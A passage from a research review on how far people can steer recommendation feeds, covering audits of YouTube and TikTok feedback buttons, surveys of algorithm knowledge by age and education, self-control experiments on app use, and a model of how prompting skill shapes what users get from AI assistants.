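Each combination of action and topic had only five accounts and about 50 recommendations in total, so the gap between 88% and 77% is hard to interpret. But the button that nearly everyone knew was among the weaker ones, and 44% of users had never heard of the strongest one.

"Don't recommend channel" worked as labeled. Almost none of the remaining unwanted videos came from channels the account had rejected; YouTube recommended similar channels instead. No action made a significant difference to the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays. Liu and colleagues always collected these next to the same on-topic video, and they suggest that the video now playing affects these recommendations more than anything the user did before. Someone who clears betting videos from their homepage could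 still open one betting clip and see a column of others next to it.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had tested the same buttons on real people. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky analysed data from more than 22,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Depending on random assignment, clicking it either triggered one of YouTube's own buttons or did nothing. The researchers compared later recommendations with the videos that people had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, deletion from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

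The same button removed 88% of unwanted videos in one study and 11% in another, partly because the studies counted different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to the rejected one, which favours a button that removes a whole channel, whereas Liu and colleagues counted anything on the topic. Differences in behaviour probably explain more of the gap. The artificial accounts pressed the button up to 40 times and watched nothing in between, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it, and some presumably went on watching similar videos.

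Liu and colleagues describe that uncontrolled behaviour as a possible confound. It is one if the question is whether the button has any effect. But an estimate of how much the button would do for Rob should include the influence of his other habits, so the lower figure may well be the better guide. A control can work very well for someone who uses it tirelessly and consistently and still do little for most people.

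The TikTok results need the same caution, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. Their accounts simulated interest in one topic, rejected it every time it appeared, and never liked, shared or followed anything. These differences from ordinary use don't all bias the results in the same direction. A real person who gets tired of betting might start watching gardening videos, and that new interest could displace betting videos faster than rejecting them alone would.

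### When audits fail to replicate

The YouTube figures are now four years old, and YouTube may have changed its buttons since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly such results go out of date. It describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits of what shapes the For You feed, which took about nine person-months. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to another's was broken. The web page that the test accounts used changed several times during the study, and by then about one item in four was an advert. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the experiment and another 15 afterwards.

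The earlier audits found that following a creator affected the feed most. But in early 2025, more than three years after the first of those audits, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos for longer had the strongest effect.

The replication may have compared a signal that TikTok received with one that it never recorded, so the result may not reflect a change in TikTok's algorithm. The researchers used EU data protection law to request the records that TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing when people operated accounts through the website, while those made in the mobile app appeared normally. An auditor who doesn't check these records could report that a control has no effect when the platform never received the instruction. Kaplan and colleagues avoided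 this problem by using the app.

Ordinary variation between feeds also makes these tests hard to interpret. Two accounts that did exactly the same thing were shown videos whose hashtags overlapped by only 10% on average, down from 35% in the earlier audit. The shift that Mosnar and colleagues attribute to longer watching is tiny by comparison, about 1 to 2% on a looser measure of overlap. They also measured personalisation by the fall in the average popularity of recommended videos, a common sign that a feed is becoming more niche, and some of those results went in the opposite direction. Average popularity fell by 2% for accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer, and by 38% for matching accounts that did not.

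Measuring the share of a feed on one topic, across several pairs of twin accounts run at the same time, is more reliable than comparing individual videos, but it still describes only a single moment. A regulator who wants to know whether a company has repaired a control, as the EU's Digital Services Act may require, needs a repeatable audit.

### What any strategy could achieve

An audit tests only the strategies its designers thought of. Sarah Dean, Sarah Rich and Benjamin Recht took a different approach in *Recommendations and User Agency* (2020), calling an item reachable for a user if some permitted change in that user's behaviour would lead the system to recommend it. These changes might be new ratings for films the user has already seen, or reactions to the next few films offered.

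Most feeds involve some chance, so Mihaela Curmei, Dean and Recht extended the idea in 2021 to probabilities. If $A_u$ is the set of things that user $u$ may do, the reachability of item $i$ is the highest probability of seeing it that any of those actions can bring about:

$$\rho(u,i) = \max_{a \in A_u} P(i \text{ is recommended to } u \mid a).$$

For content that a person wants to avoid, the natural counterpart is the minimum.

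Suppose an app describes Rob by two non-negative numbers, $c$ for cooking and $s$ for sport. It scores a recipe as $c$, match highlights as $s$, and a film about what footballers eat as $0.4c + 0.4s$. The larger of $c$ and $s$ is always at least half their sum, and the film scores only 0.4 of that sum, so the film can never come first. If the app shows only its top choice, nothing Rob does will get him the film, even if he would like it best.

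If the app shows two videos, the film becomes reachable, but Rob has to pretend to like one subject less than he does. With $c = s = 1$, the recipe and the highlights both score 1 and the film scores 0.8, so he misses the film because he likes both subjects equally. If he feigns indifference to sport until $s$ falls to 0.1, the recipe scores 1, the film 0.44 and the highlights 0.1, and the app shows him the film. Cen and colleagues' horror lover similarly has to ignore comedies she likes.

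The company could fix this by changing how it represents videos or how it selects them. Curmei and colleagues argue that greater reachability doesn't necessarily make a system's predictions less accurate.

The calculation needs the company's model, which outsiders rarely have, but they can search for good strategies by trial and error. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that tries actions such as liking and skipping on TikTok and uses reinforcement learning to learn which ones bring the feed closer to a chosen topic and mood. When the program ran, TikTok showed twice as much negative mental-health content as in a comparison run. A successful search like this proves that a feed is reachable, but if the search fails, a better strategy may still exist.

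A more serious limit, for anyone asking whom a system serves, is that reachability measures the highest probability a user could achieve and ignores the effort required. Suppose a recipe from a small channel has a 1% chance of appearing if a user does nothing, 5% after ten taps and 40% after 300. Its reachability is 40% for everybody, including people who will never tap 300 times.

One remedy would be to count only the actions whose steering cost is within a person's budget $b$:

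$$\rho_b(u,i) = \max_{a \in A_u,\ \text{cost}(a) \le b} P(i \text{ is recommended to } u \mid a).$$

Someone who can spare ten taps then scores 5%, and someone who can spare 300 scores 40%. Knowledge also matters, because a button Rob has never heard of is not really in his $A_u$, however many taps he can spare.

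## Measuring how knowledge and age affect steering

Rob has never pressed "Not interested" because he doesn't know the button exists. Studies that help show how many people are like him, and whether they are mainly older or less educated, measure four different things. Awareness means knowing that software selects what appears in a feed. Correct knowledge means knowing what the software responds to. An attempt is any deliberate act of steering, such as flicking past a betting clip. Success means that the feed then fits the person's considered interests better.

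Awareness, knowledge, attempts to steer and success don't always go together. Many people presumably know that TikTok tracks watch time but never act on it. Others act on a theory that could backfire. One participant in Cen and colleagues' study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. Population surveys mostly cover awareness and knowledge, while experiments and surveys of button use cover attempts. Evidence of success comes mainly from artificial accounts, which can't show whether 70-year-olds are less successful than 20-year-olds.

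### Surveys of awareness and knowledge

The main surveys of adults date from 2022 or earlier, but they still give the clearest picture of how knowledge varies with age and education. *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide* (Eder and Sjøvaag, 2024) summarises findings from Norway, where most people reported little or no awareness of algorithms, and reported awareness was highest among the young and the most educated. The table adds results from that paper's own analysis of a German survey, from *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, 2021), and from *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* (Chung and Wihbey, 2024).

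| Country | Sample and date | What the figures show | By age | By education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,106 people, July–August 2019 | Share who believe that media algorithms are neutral and unbiased | 42% at 18–34, 62% at 55 and over | 31% of the most educated, 68% of the least |
| United States | 1,415 people, April–September 2021 | Correct answers out of 9 | 6.4 at 18–24, 5.7 at 65 and over | No significant difference |
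| United Kingdom | 1,435 people, same period | Correct answers out of 9 | 6.5 at 18–24, 5.8 at 65 and over | No significant difference |
| South Korea | 1,798 people, same period | Correct answers out of 9 | 5.4 at 18–24, 4.6 at 65 and over | More educated people scored higher |
| Mexico | 784 people, same period | Correct answers out of 9 | No significant difference | More educated people scored higher |
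| Germany | 545 people, January 2022 | Share who say they know a lot about algorithms | 32% at 18–24, with the least knowledge among over-65s | 27% of the most educated |

The gaps look largest in the Dutch study. Zarouali and colleagues gave people five false statements about algorithms in the media and counted how many each person believed. On every statement, the gap between the least and most educated (17 to 38 percentage points) was wider than the gap between the oldest and youngest (6 to 20 points). But because the correct answer was always "false", the test also penalised people who tend to agree with survey statements. Two of the statements, that algorithms reason as well as humans and that they will replace workers in the media, are harder to call misconceptions in 2026 than they were in 2019. None of the five concerns how a user can influence a feed, so Rob could answer them all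 correctly without knowing about the button.

The German figures are self-reported, so they partly reflect confidence. In Germany, 23% of men said they knew a lot about algorithms, compared with 9% of women. When Chung and Wihbey tested people's knowledge instead, they found no significant gender difference in the United States, the United Kingdom or Mexico. But men scored higher in South Korea, and women held more misconceptions in the Dutch survey, so confidence probably doesn't fully explain the gender gap. It could also inflate the German gap between young and old.

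Chung and Wihbey's test suggests that age matters only modestly. The test had nine yes-or-no questions about Facebook and X, so guessing would give an average score of 4.5, which is about what South Koreans over 65 scored. Given the spread of scores, a randomly chosen American aged 18–24 would outscore one aged 65 or over only about 60% of the time. Americans between 35 and 64 scored nearly as well as the young, and the clearest drop comes after 65. Political views predicted scores better than age did in both the United States and the United Kingdom, with liberals scoring higher than conservatives. Only three of the questions have much to do with steering. One is about whether a user's own actions affect the feed, and two are about whether Facebook and X let people adjust what they see.

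The clearest evidence that being aware of algorithms differs from understanding them comes from Slovenia. *Disentangling the role of algorithm awareness and knowledge in digital inequalities* (2024) reports a face-to-face survey of 802 internet users, conducted between April and August 2022. Five true-or-false statements tested whether people knew where algorithms are used, and another five tested whether they understood how algorithms work and what this means for users. Depending on the statement, 39% to 64% of people answered correctly on awareness and 8% to 52% on knowledge, with "I don't know" counted as wrong. People who could get online in more ways and on more devices were more aware of algorithms but did not know more about how they work. People with better general internet skills tended to score higher on both. A survey at one point in time can't establish cause, but the pattern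 suggests that being surrounded by technology makes people notice algorithms without teaching them much about them.

### The music-player experiment

The best evidence on attempts to steer comes from Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment. They recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online service that supplies research participants, and analysed 657 of them after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. They promised half the participants personal recommendations and told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes.

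People listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second, some were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told nothing new. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people believed about the algorithm.

People in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 in the listening-time group. That is 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. People who were told nothing new averaged about halfway between the two. So the listening-time group cut back on liking and disliking, although nobody had mentioned those buttons to them, presumably because they had assumed until then that likes count.

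Promising people recommendations also made them more active. It added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and about 7 other clicks on the player. But it did not clearly make them follow the description more closely. Someone who wants good recommendations from an algorithm that tracks listening time should play favourites for longer and cut other songs short, which would make their listening times more varied. Listening times instead varied less among people who expected recommendations.

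The researchers expected younger people to steer more. They planned to look at participants under 25, but only 72 people that young took part, so they split the sample at age 35 instead. They also compared people who use music apps more than once a week with those who use them less. The table shows how many extra actions the promise of recommendations produced in each group.

| Extra actions | Under 35 | Over 35 | Frequent users | Infrequent users |
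|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Skips within five seconds | 5.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Other clicks on the player | 2.7 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

People over 35 also steered, but mostly by pressing buttons, whereas younger people skipped. Frequent users responded more to the promise than infrequent users, perhaps because they had more practice or more to gain from good recommendations. Only two of these differences were statistically significant: quick skips between the age groups, and likes and dislikes between frequent and infrequent users.

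All of these subgroup tests had low statistical power, so they could easily miss a real difference. For example, hearing that likes count increased the number of likes and dislikes by 3.6 among the under-35s and 2.2 among the over-35s. The margin of error around that gap runs from about 1 in favour of the older group to 4 in favour of the younger one. The average effect across everyone was only 2.9, so the age gap could be substantial.

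Participants also described what they do outside the laboratory. About 47% clearly described steering, such as leaving a playlist running for a day or two to get similar songs recommended, or keeping several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link doesn't affect the main one. This figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

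### Why the surveys and the experiment disagree

Surveys find that older people know less about algorithms, yet older people in the experiment tried to steer about as much as younger people. Different age groupings explain part of this conflict. The surveys find the lowest knowledge among people over 55 or 65, whereas the older group in the experiment starts at 35. If Chung and Wihbey's American sample were split at 35, the gap in knowledge would also be small.

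The experiment probably also attracted few older people like Rob. Its participants had signed up for online studies and passed attention checks, and 70% of them used music apps at least a few times a week. The German and Slovenian interviewers met people face to face, which is a better way to reach someone like him.

Another possibility is that the experiment removed the obstacle that the surveys had found. It gave most participants a description of what the algorithm tracks, and the player kept its like, dislike and skip buttons visible. Rob would have learned more about steering from one sentence on that screen than from years of scrolling. Both age groups changed their behaviour significantly when they heard that likes count, which fits this explanation. But the description can't have been essential, because the promise of recommendations raised activity even among people who heard nothing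 about how the algorithm works. Visible buttons and a reason to press them may have been enough for those participants.

If this is right, hard-to-find and unexplained controls keep older people from steering in everyday life more than unwillingness does. But the experiment lasted only ten minutes, so it provides little evidence about who would keep steering for months, which also takes self-control.

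The study also can't show whose attempts would have worked, because the songs were random. Two groups that try equally hard may get different results if one presses buttons and the other skips. In Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit, the "Not interested" button usually worked better than skipping, so the older participants' habits might work better on some apps.

### Children and teenagers

Newer data on who uses feed controls come mainly from children. *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, includes a survey of 1,735 children aged 8 to 17, conducted in November and December 2025. Half said they had used a negative-feedback button to reduce harmful content in their feeds. The most popular button was "Not interested", used by 35%, while 23% had used "Dislike". About a third had blocked someone. In another Ofcom study, a 12-year-old girl accurately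 explained that videos marked "Not interested" appear less often afterwards.

Use doesn't simply rise as children get older. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the share using "Dislike" fell from 27% in spring 2025 to 20% at the end of the year. Children who have used a button also don't necessarily use it on harmful content. When Ofcom asked a separate sample of 11- to 17-year-olds how they had reacted to such content, 47% said they had ignored it or scrolled past, and 15% said they had used a tool such as "Not interested". Scrolling past also sends a signal, though perhaps not one the child intends.

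Children's understanding may lag behind their use of the buttons. MLex's *UK children’s use of online platforms outpaces their risk awareness, study finds* (2026) reports that Ofcom-sponsored research found a mixed understanding of risks such as algorithms.

Chinese short-video apps have a youth mode that replaces most of this effort with one switch. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied it on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and its rival Kwai. They used artificial teenage accounts to collect videos and a classifier to look for content such as self-harm, dangerous stunts and sexualised images of minors. With youth mode on, they found no harmful videos among 5,863 on Douyin and 2,688 on Kwai. Across the whole study, the classifier flagged about 6% of 186,727 videos collected over six months. Some of those may be false alarms, because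 the classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless videos in testing, but youth mode clearly works as a filter.

Most of the 683 pupils Zhou and colleagues surveyed at two schools did not use youth mode. The share who did fell from 41.5% at ages 12 and 13 to 30.6% at 16 and 17. Depending on age, between 47% and 67% of non-users thought it unnecessary, and between 31% and 45% found the content dull or the restrictions excessive. Parents also insisted on it less as their children got older. Two schools can't represent a country, but these answers are evidence against the idea that people go without protection mainly because they haven't heard of it.

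Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure of adoption and call for a more engaging, less paternalistic youth mode. The teenagers may also have good reason not to use the current one. Turning it on takes one tap, but it may make the feed much less enjoyable, because a feed can avoid harmful videos by leaving out much of what a 16-year-old reasonably wants to watch. The study did not measure how well the remaining videos served anyone.

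Teenagers who leave youth mode off get an ordinary feed that barely takes their age into account. Accounts with declared ages of 13, 15 and 17 encountered harmful videos at similar rates. How an account was used had more influence than its declared age. When one account opened the comments under more than 50 harmful videos, without liking or posting anything, the harmful share of its feed rose from 32% that day to 51% the next, then fell to about 12% within a week. The size of the effect is uncertain, because this was one account with no matched account for comparison, and 32% was already far above its October average of 4%. Still, a teenager who reads the comments because a video is shocking may unknowingly cause the feed to show more like it.

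### Whether teaching helps

If lack of knowledge stops Rob, teaching him should help. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by teaching one group how a real feed works, leaving another group alone, and comparing their feeds afterwards. The music-player experiment comes closest. It shows that a sentence of explanation can change what people do within minutes, but not that the change lasts or gets them anything better.

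Evidence from schools is encouraging but weak. Ofcom reports that 85% of children aged 8 to 17 have had lessons about being online, and that 93% of those children found them useful. Only 23% had such lessons regularly, and finding a lesson useful doesn't show that a pupil's feed improved. In the Dutch survey, Zarouali and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education and other sources of information. People who had learned about algorithms from the media or their own experience held significantly fewer misconceptions, but people who had learned about them at school did not. Having no source of information was the strongest predictor of misconceptions, although people with no interest in algorithms are also unlikely to look for information about them.

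Chung and Wihbey recommend literacy programmes, partly because people who scored higher on their test were more inclined to act against misinformation. That link between knowledge and intentions doesn't show that teaching would change either. The United States has the highest share of 15-year-olds who receive digital literacy education, followed by the United Kingdom, Mexico and South Korea, and the four countries' test scores fall in the same order. This pattern suggests that teaching might raise knowledge, but it covers only four countries, and the people who took the test were adults, most of whom had left school long before those lessons began.

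There is also a limit to what anyone can learn about some feeds. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They did well only when the algorithm followed a concept they recognised, the concept was a single idea, and they applied it the same way the algorithm did. Otherwise, they did little better than chance.

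Simpler software was not always easier to predict. People could predict some algorithms built on large language models but failed to predict some that only counted words. Most large platforms, though, rank posts by combining several predictions, and it is hard to think of that combination as one familiar idea. An accurate course on how such a feed works could still leave students unable to predict what the feed will do.

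They may not need to. Rob can get rid of betting clips without predicting how the app ranks any two videos, as long as he knows which button to press. Going by Liu and colleagues' results, a short lesson for YouTube users might just tell them to press "Not interested" instead of the more familiar "Dislike". A lesson this specific would be quick to teach, but it would go out of date as soon as the company moved the button or changed what it does.

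If such a lesson raised the share of people who use a control from 35% to 45%, a trial would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the lesson raises use by ten percentage points more among younger people than older people would take roughly 3,000 people in total, more than four times as many as Cen and colleagues analysed. Researchers would also have to recruit many people over 65 by some means other than an online panel, and examine everyone's feeds a month or more later rather than only count button presses.

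## Measuring how time, attention and self-control affect steering

Suppose a friend shows Rob the "Not interested" button and explains that the app tracks what he watches. He now knows most of what Ines knows, but his feed may not change. To change it, he has to press the button at eleven at night, when he is tired and a betting clip is already playing, and again for the next clip. On nights when he doesn't bother, the app still tracks what he watches.

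*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on predicting which social media sessions people will regret, explains that people often scroll instead of pursuing a long-term goal because scrolling is rewarding and takes almost no effort, while the goal takes work and may bring no reward. Steering has both of these disadvantages too. The paper also cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with something else that matters to the person.

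### Wanting to stop and carrying on

In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) measured how often people stay on their phones when they think they should stop. They recruited 37 American adults who spent at least three hours a day on their phones and wanted to cut down. For two weeks or more, an Android app interrupted them up to 16 times a day and asked them to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether they should stop or continue. It then recorded how long they kept using their phones.

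People leaned towards stopping in 28.3% of the 5,772 reports. In about half of those (14.9% of all reports), they continued for more than five minutes. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the questions tended to reach people during long sessions. Sessions with a question lasted 17 minutes on average, compared with 8 minutes for all sessions.

The gap between intention and behaviour was wider in social and video apps than in messaging apps, and wider between 10 pm and 6 am than in the morning. It widened at night mainly because people felt more strongly that they should stop. But that feeling isn't always a settled view. One man with insomnia told the researchers that he used his phone to calm his anxiety about sleeping, which he knew was not ideal but "good enough for now".

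A rough calculation shows how such evenings could undo Rob's steering, though Zheng and Choe did not study feeds. Suppose the app offers him 10 betting clips in the morning, all of which he skips, and 40 at night, of which he finishes 32. He has then finished 64% of the day's betting clips. In the earlier example from Shirali's model, the algorithm did better by offering something else only if the listener accepted the tempting item less than half the time. By that standard, Rob's skipping in the morning would not be enough to make the app stop offering betting clips. An app that took account of the hour might serve him even worse, because it could hold the clips until night, when he is least able to refuse them.

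### Choosing quickly and choosing slowly

People's behaviour can depart from their considered interests within a minute. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* tested participants' own preferences in two ways before they curated feeds for fictional personas. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and were told to react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

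The final sample was 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. They gave significantly more coins to reliable news sources than to unreliable ones, but they did not engage with the reliable sources significantly more.

The study interviewed only people who showed a gap, as 34 of the 38 people who took the test did. The criterion was easy to meet, because it only required someone to engage with a low-quality post and then give that kind of content one coin or none. An even split of ten coins among eight posts would be 1.25 each, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection. People also had to rush the first task but not the second, so the study can't separate the effect of time pressure from the difference between clicking on something and valuing it.

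Participants who had an hour and a researcher to talk to built feeds that overlapped less with an engagement-based ranking than random selections did. They threw out posts that seemed biased or conspiratorial, and one put Fox News next to CNN for balance. Four participants came close to reproducing the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but could not tell which outlets were reliable, even with the extra time.

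The study did not check whether any participants later changed their own feeds. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones, and that the controls that might have helped were hidden in the settings.

### How much use comes from weak self-control

The best-known estimate of how much self-control matters comes from a much larger experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020, the researchers tracked how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their Android phones. They define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance.

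A random group of participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. This reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Limits were optional, but 89% set one tight enough to matter. Participants would have saved 53 minutes a day if they had kept to their limits, but they often snoozed the limits. About half the time they did save went to other apps on the same phone.

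Participants chosen in a second random draw were offered $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day while the payments lasted. After the payments ended, they still used them 19 minutes less per day for three weeks and 12 minutes less per day for the next three, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in a model. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the main estimate treats this as the whole immediate effect of self-control problems. Habit then adds to it. Judging by how the effect of the payments faded, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after that, and about 0.49 over all later periods. For someone who overuses the apps all the time, these additions build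 on one another, and the total is

$$\frac{24.3}{1-0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day.}$$

Participants averaged 153 minutes a day, so the model attributes 31% of their use to self-control problems.

The 22 minutes was measured directly, but the 48 minutes depends on the model, and one of the model's predictions failed. If habits worked as the model assumes, the time saved by the limits should have grown as old habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. It assumes that the limits removed every self-control problem, which can't be true if people kept snoozing them. The estimate also rises when the researchers weight their sample to resemble the American population.

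Participants also differ widely from the average. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for about a quarter of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic and did not track TikTok. Its surveys also guided people through setting their limits, but before the experiment only 5% were using any app to limit their phone use. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief that revisits the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest that people rarely use the limits built into phones and platforms partly because these are hard to find in settings menus. They also warn that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, which may have changed how much people overuse these apps.

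The experiment measured how long people used the apps, and nobody in it tried to steer a feed. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company that treats watch time as preference gets nearly a third of its data from use that people would have chosen in advance to avoid. The estimate doesn't show which content they would have avoided, since Rob could also spend longer than he intended on recipes.

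A less famous result from the experiment is more relevant to steering. Participants understood that what they did now would affect what they wanted later, but they hardly acted on it. They learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began, and they correctly predicted that cutting down would have lasting effects. Starting early would therefore have made the money easier to earn. According to the model, a fully forward-looking person would have cut about 16 minutes a day during those three weeks, but participants cut only about 2. Steering requires the same kind of early sacrifice, so explaining the algorithm to Rob may not be enough to make him look as far ahead as the critical horizon.

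### Interrupting the scroll

An interruption might help at the moment self-control fails. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds for a week on 104 Android users in the United States and the United Kingdom. When someone had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without a break, an app randomly chose a pop-up that suggested stopping, black spots that spread over the screen, or vibrations that grew stronger. The spots and vibrations took three and a half minutes to reach full strength. Once people stopped, they rated the interruption on measures such as how useful it was and how much control they felt they had.

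| | Pop-up | Vibrations | Black spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the person stopped | 7 seconds | 28 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Another long session began within five minutes | 12.5% | 14.4% | 14.2% |

Participants had also filled in questionnaires about their self-control and impulsivity. People with low self-control stopped sooner after the pop-up than after the vibrations, while people with high self-control responded about equally fast to both. Self-control made no clear difference to how soon people stopped after the black spots. Highly impulsive people rated the spots as less effective than the pop-up, but those ratings measure opinion rather than behavior. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that people with low self-control and high impulsivity benefited from the pop-up but not from either gradual intervention, which is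 a broader claim than their results support. The study had no comparison group that scrolled without interruption, so it can't show that the gradual interventions failed to help anyone.

The findings on impulsivity are also hard to reconcile with those on self-control. The pop-up's advantage over the vibrations in stopping time was biggest among the least impulsive people. Impulsive people tended to have low self-control, so given the self-control findings, the advantage should have been biggest among the most impulsive. The statistical model included both traits at once, so their effects are difficult to separate. The self-control result is more robust, since it held up when the researchers included up to 214 participants.

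Some of the pop-up's overall advantage may come from how easy it is to notice. The app added 90% of the black spots in the last 30 seconds before full strength, so a person who stopped after 56 seconds had seen very few of them. With a different schedule, the pop-up might not have performed best.

The pop-up may get Rob off the app sooner, but it appears after he has watched 15 minutes of video, and the company can use all of that viewing to choose what he sees tomorrow.

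### Who has time for settings

There is very little direct evidence on whether income, working hours, caring duties or disability change how much time people can spend on settings. The studies above come closest, but none timed anyone using a feed's controls.

Zheng and Choe found no clear difference between full-time workers and others in the gap between intention and behaviour, but with 37 participants they could easily have missed one. Allcott and colleagues found that the time limits improved people's survey answers, such as how addicted they felt, by similar amounts whatever their age or education, but the planned comparisons did not include income. In the study by Meinhardt and colleagues, stress and multitasking made no clear difference to which interruption worked best. Milton and colleagues' workshops on mental health and feeds give some insight into how disability might affect steering,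 but they had no comparison group. None of these analyses included caring duties.

Everything else is inference, mostly from research on time poverty, which means having too little time for rest and leisure after paid work, housework and commuting. *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020), a paper about road tolls, summarises research finding that poorer households need more time to meet their basic needs, while richer ones can save time by paying someone else to do chores. Psychologists who study scarcity add that being short of money or time takes up attention that people need for other things. A single parent with two jobs would then have less time and attention for settings than a well-paid professional with a cleaner. Each act of steering may also take more effort for some disabled people, for instance if a hand tremor makes a long press difficult.

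These inferences are plausible, but lack of time is probably not what stops most heavy users from steering. In Kaplan and colleagues' preliminary test on TikTok, about ten presses removed most cooking videos, and people who scroll for two hours a day have time for that. Income is also an unreliable guide to free time, because families can work their way out of poverty but end up short of time.

Time may matter more for people who use an app only a little, because learning the controls takes them about as long as it takes anyone else. Suppose finding and understanding the controls takes 20 minutes, and using them saves a tenth of the time a person spends in the app. Someone who scrolls for two hours a day recovers the 20 minutes in less than two days. Someone who scrolls for ten minutes a day needs 20 days. A busy parent who scrolls that little could know about the controls, have excellent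 self-control, and still sensibly decide not to learn them. In the company's records, that parent would look much like someone who had never heard of the controls.

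## Measuring how skill affects what people get from AI assistants

An app can fill Rob's feed without any help from him, but an assistant produces nothing until someone asks. Suppose Ines asks an assistant for five cheap, nut-free dinners for two that take under half an hour, and Rob types "dinner ideas" into the same one. It will probably serve Ines better. An assistant's default service is what it returns for a plain first request like Rob's. The gap between that and what Ines gets depends on her skill, but also on the model, since a better model may give a more useful answer to a two-word request.

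### Separating the model from the user

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, describe a person who keeps refining a request until more work isn't worth it. In their formula, $\theta$ is the model's capacity to turn instructions into the right output, $s$ is the person's skill at giving instructions, and $x$ is the effort they put in. The quality of the result is $1-e^{-\theta s x}$, which starts at 0 and approaches 1 ever more slowly as the person works. Each unit of effort costs $k$ in time or concentration. The person stops when one more unit would cost as much as it adds, and quality at that point is

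$$Q^* = 1-\frac{k}{\theta s}.$$

This is the highest quality that is worth the person's effort. Anyone with some skill could get closer to 1 by putting in more effort. If $\theta s$ is below $k$, even the first unit of effort is more trouble than the improvement is worth, so the person makes no effort and gets nothing.

The table uses invented values, with $k = 0.05$. Rob's father has barely touched a chatbot.

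| | Skill $s$ | Quality with a weaker model ($\theta=0.5$) | Quality with a better model ($\theta=0.9$) | Effort with the weaker model | Effort with the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob's father | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rob | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Ines | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The better model narrows the gap between Rob and Ines from 0.38 to 0.21. But Rob also works harder for his result, and once a penalty for effort is subtracted, the gap narrows only from 0.46 to 0.38. Measuring only the finished work would therefore overstate how much the upgrade helped Rob.

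Rob's father gets nothing from either model, and the gap between him and his son is wider with the better one. Many people get nothing from chatbots because they don't use them. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* reports that the share of U.S. adults who use them rose from a third in 2024 to about half by February 2026. The other half may have many reasons for not using them besides a lack of skill.

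Only the ratio $k/(\theta s)$ affects the final quality, so making effort twice as burdensome lowers quality exactly as much as halving someone's skill. A tired nurse who writes excellent prompts could get the same result as a well-rested beginner. To separate the effect of skill from that of limited time, an investigator would have to record how long people worked as well as the quality of their results.

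### Replaying people's prompts

To measure the two contributions, Jahani and colleagues ran an online experiment in December 2023 and analysed results from 1,893 people. Each person had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts at recreating a target picture with an image generator, and the 20% who came closest earned a large bonus. Participants were randomly assigned, without being told which they had, to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge.

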